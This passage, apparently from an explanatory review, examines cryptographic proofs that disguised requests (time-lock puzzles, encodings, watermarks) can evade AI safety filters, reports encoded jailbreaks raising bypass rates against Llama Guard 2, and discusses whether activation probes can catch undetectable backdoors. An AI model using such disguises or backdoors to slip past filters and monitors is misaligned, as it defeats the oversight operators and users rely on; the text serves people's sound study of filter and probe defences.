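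The theorem on filtering answers concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure directly. Within that scope, it seems to apply to exchange classifiers, which see both sides of the conversation. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

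Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that this proof changes the standard of harm as well as the model. The new model hides a message in its answer. The answer counts as harmful under the new standard, which can detect the message, but the filter fails because it can't read it. Villa and colleagues say this contradicts their own requirement that a system behave properly when nobody is attacking it. The objection is a good one for a topic filter with a fixed rule, because the theorem doesn't show that a filter must miss a dose written in plain English.

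Villa and colleagues also prove that if a model meets one requirement even under attack, and a separate filter reliably enforces another, the combination meets both. This lets a developer work on usefulness and safety separately. However, the theorem assumes that a secure filter already exists, and Villa and colleagues accept that such a filter might have to be about as complex as the model.

The last row of the table covers filters that change a request before passing it on. A small change in wording would probably destroy a hidden time-lock puzzle, because the model has to recover it from the exact text. Some watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a text's wording, are designed to survive editing. A filter that makes only edits the watermark survives can't remove the signal that makes the constructed model misbehave.

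No known watermark survives every possible edit, so a filter that rewrote each request from scratch could fall outside this theorem. But it might also change what the supermarket's customer meant, for example by turning "without nuts" into "with nuts".

### Do the proofs apply to real filters?

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may look contrived, but argue that an outsider's filter has to work with any model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also cite a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This example is a reason to take theoretical weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't show how often they lead to real attacks.

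The proof relies on a model specially constructed to look for hidden puzzles without being told to. An ordinary model would need instructions to do this, and a filter can block those instructions, much as Anthropic's 2025 request classifier blocked attempts to set up a code. The theorem therefore doesn't show that undetectable requests exist for a normally trained model.

Experiments show that simpler disguises can get past real filters. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers got disguised requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. Their lead author, Jaiden Fairoze, said, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." Ball and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that encoding known jailbreak prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%.

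These filters failed to read text that the protected model might understand, and the proof relies on the same kind of failure. But ordinary software can undo simple encodings quickly, so the filters could have caught more with little extra time. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem's main claim, that some disguises take too long for a fast filter to undo.

The existence of a disguise also doesn't show how often people use it, and an operator can accept an imperfect filter if its miss rate is low. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, and then a tenth of all harmful requests start to arrive in a form it can't detect. Its recall falls to about 85.5%, which may still be useful. But its usefulness also depends on who is sending the requests. The people who learn the method first may be the most capable ones, and the filter would catch almost none of their disguised requests.

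Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate, as Anthropic's tests showed. The proofs assume little or no such loss. Ball and colleagues' constructed model answers a hidden request almost exactly as it would answer an open one, and Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model applies codes without mistakes. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of Glukhov and colleagues' paper, says that existing models may not meet this assumption, but that more powerful models and tools such as code interpreters would bring them closer to it. The loss of accuracy therefore provides protection today, but it is likely to shrink as models improve.

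### Do probes escape the theorems?

All of Ball and colleagues' results concern filters without access to the model's internals. The researchers conclude from this that government auditors should have that access. A probe already reads the model's internals, so the theorems as written don't apply to it.

A probe may also avoid the underlying problem with time-lock puzzles, which is that the filter has no time to solve them. Once the model has solved the puzzle and uncovered the request, its activations should reveal something of the request, as with other disguises.

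This works only if the probe detects the request in whatever form the model represents it. The probe also has to keep running while the model works, because at first the model has received only the locked puzzle. If the model uses an outside tool to solve the puzzle, the hidden request first appears in the tool's output.

Glukhov and colleagues left probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) out of their analysis because activations are only a proxy for what a text means, and probes can make mistakes. That is a good reason not to claim a guarantee, but a probe can still have a low miss rate, which an operator can measure.

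The problem is worse if someone has deliberately built hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, into the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with a complete description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this strongest guarantee was proved for one specific kind of model, far simpler than a chatbot. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) studies the same standard for neural networks in general.

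Those papers are about inspecting a model for a backdoor, whereas a probe has to notice when a backdoor is being used. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this second task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives.

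The defender can succeed if the function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. If the function can be any circuit of manageable size, the defender can't always succeed efficiently, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. A large language model is probably closer to a general circuit than to an efficiently learnable function, so reading its activations gives no general guarantee against a skilled attacker who built it.

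*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers the natural reply that "SGD is not a cryptographer", meaning that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, seems unlikely to invent cryptographic scrambling by accident. The paper suggests that safety training might still teach a model to represent things in ways that probes miss, but this is a hypothesis that the cryptographic theorems don't prove.

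How far a probe can be trusted therefore depends heavily on who trained the model. A company that trained its own model and controlled the data has good reason to expect a probe to help with disguised text that a fast text filter can't decode. If the supermarket downloaded a model from a stranger, it could run the same kind of probe, but it couldn't rule out a backdoor designed to evade the probe.
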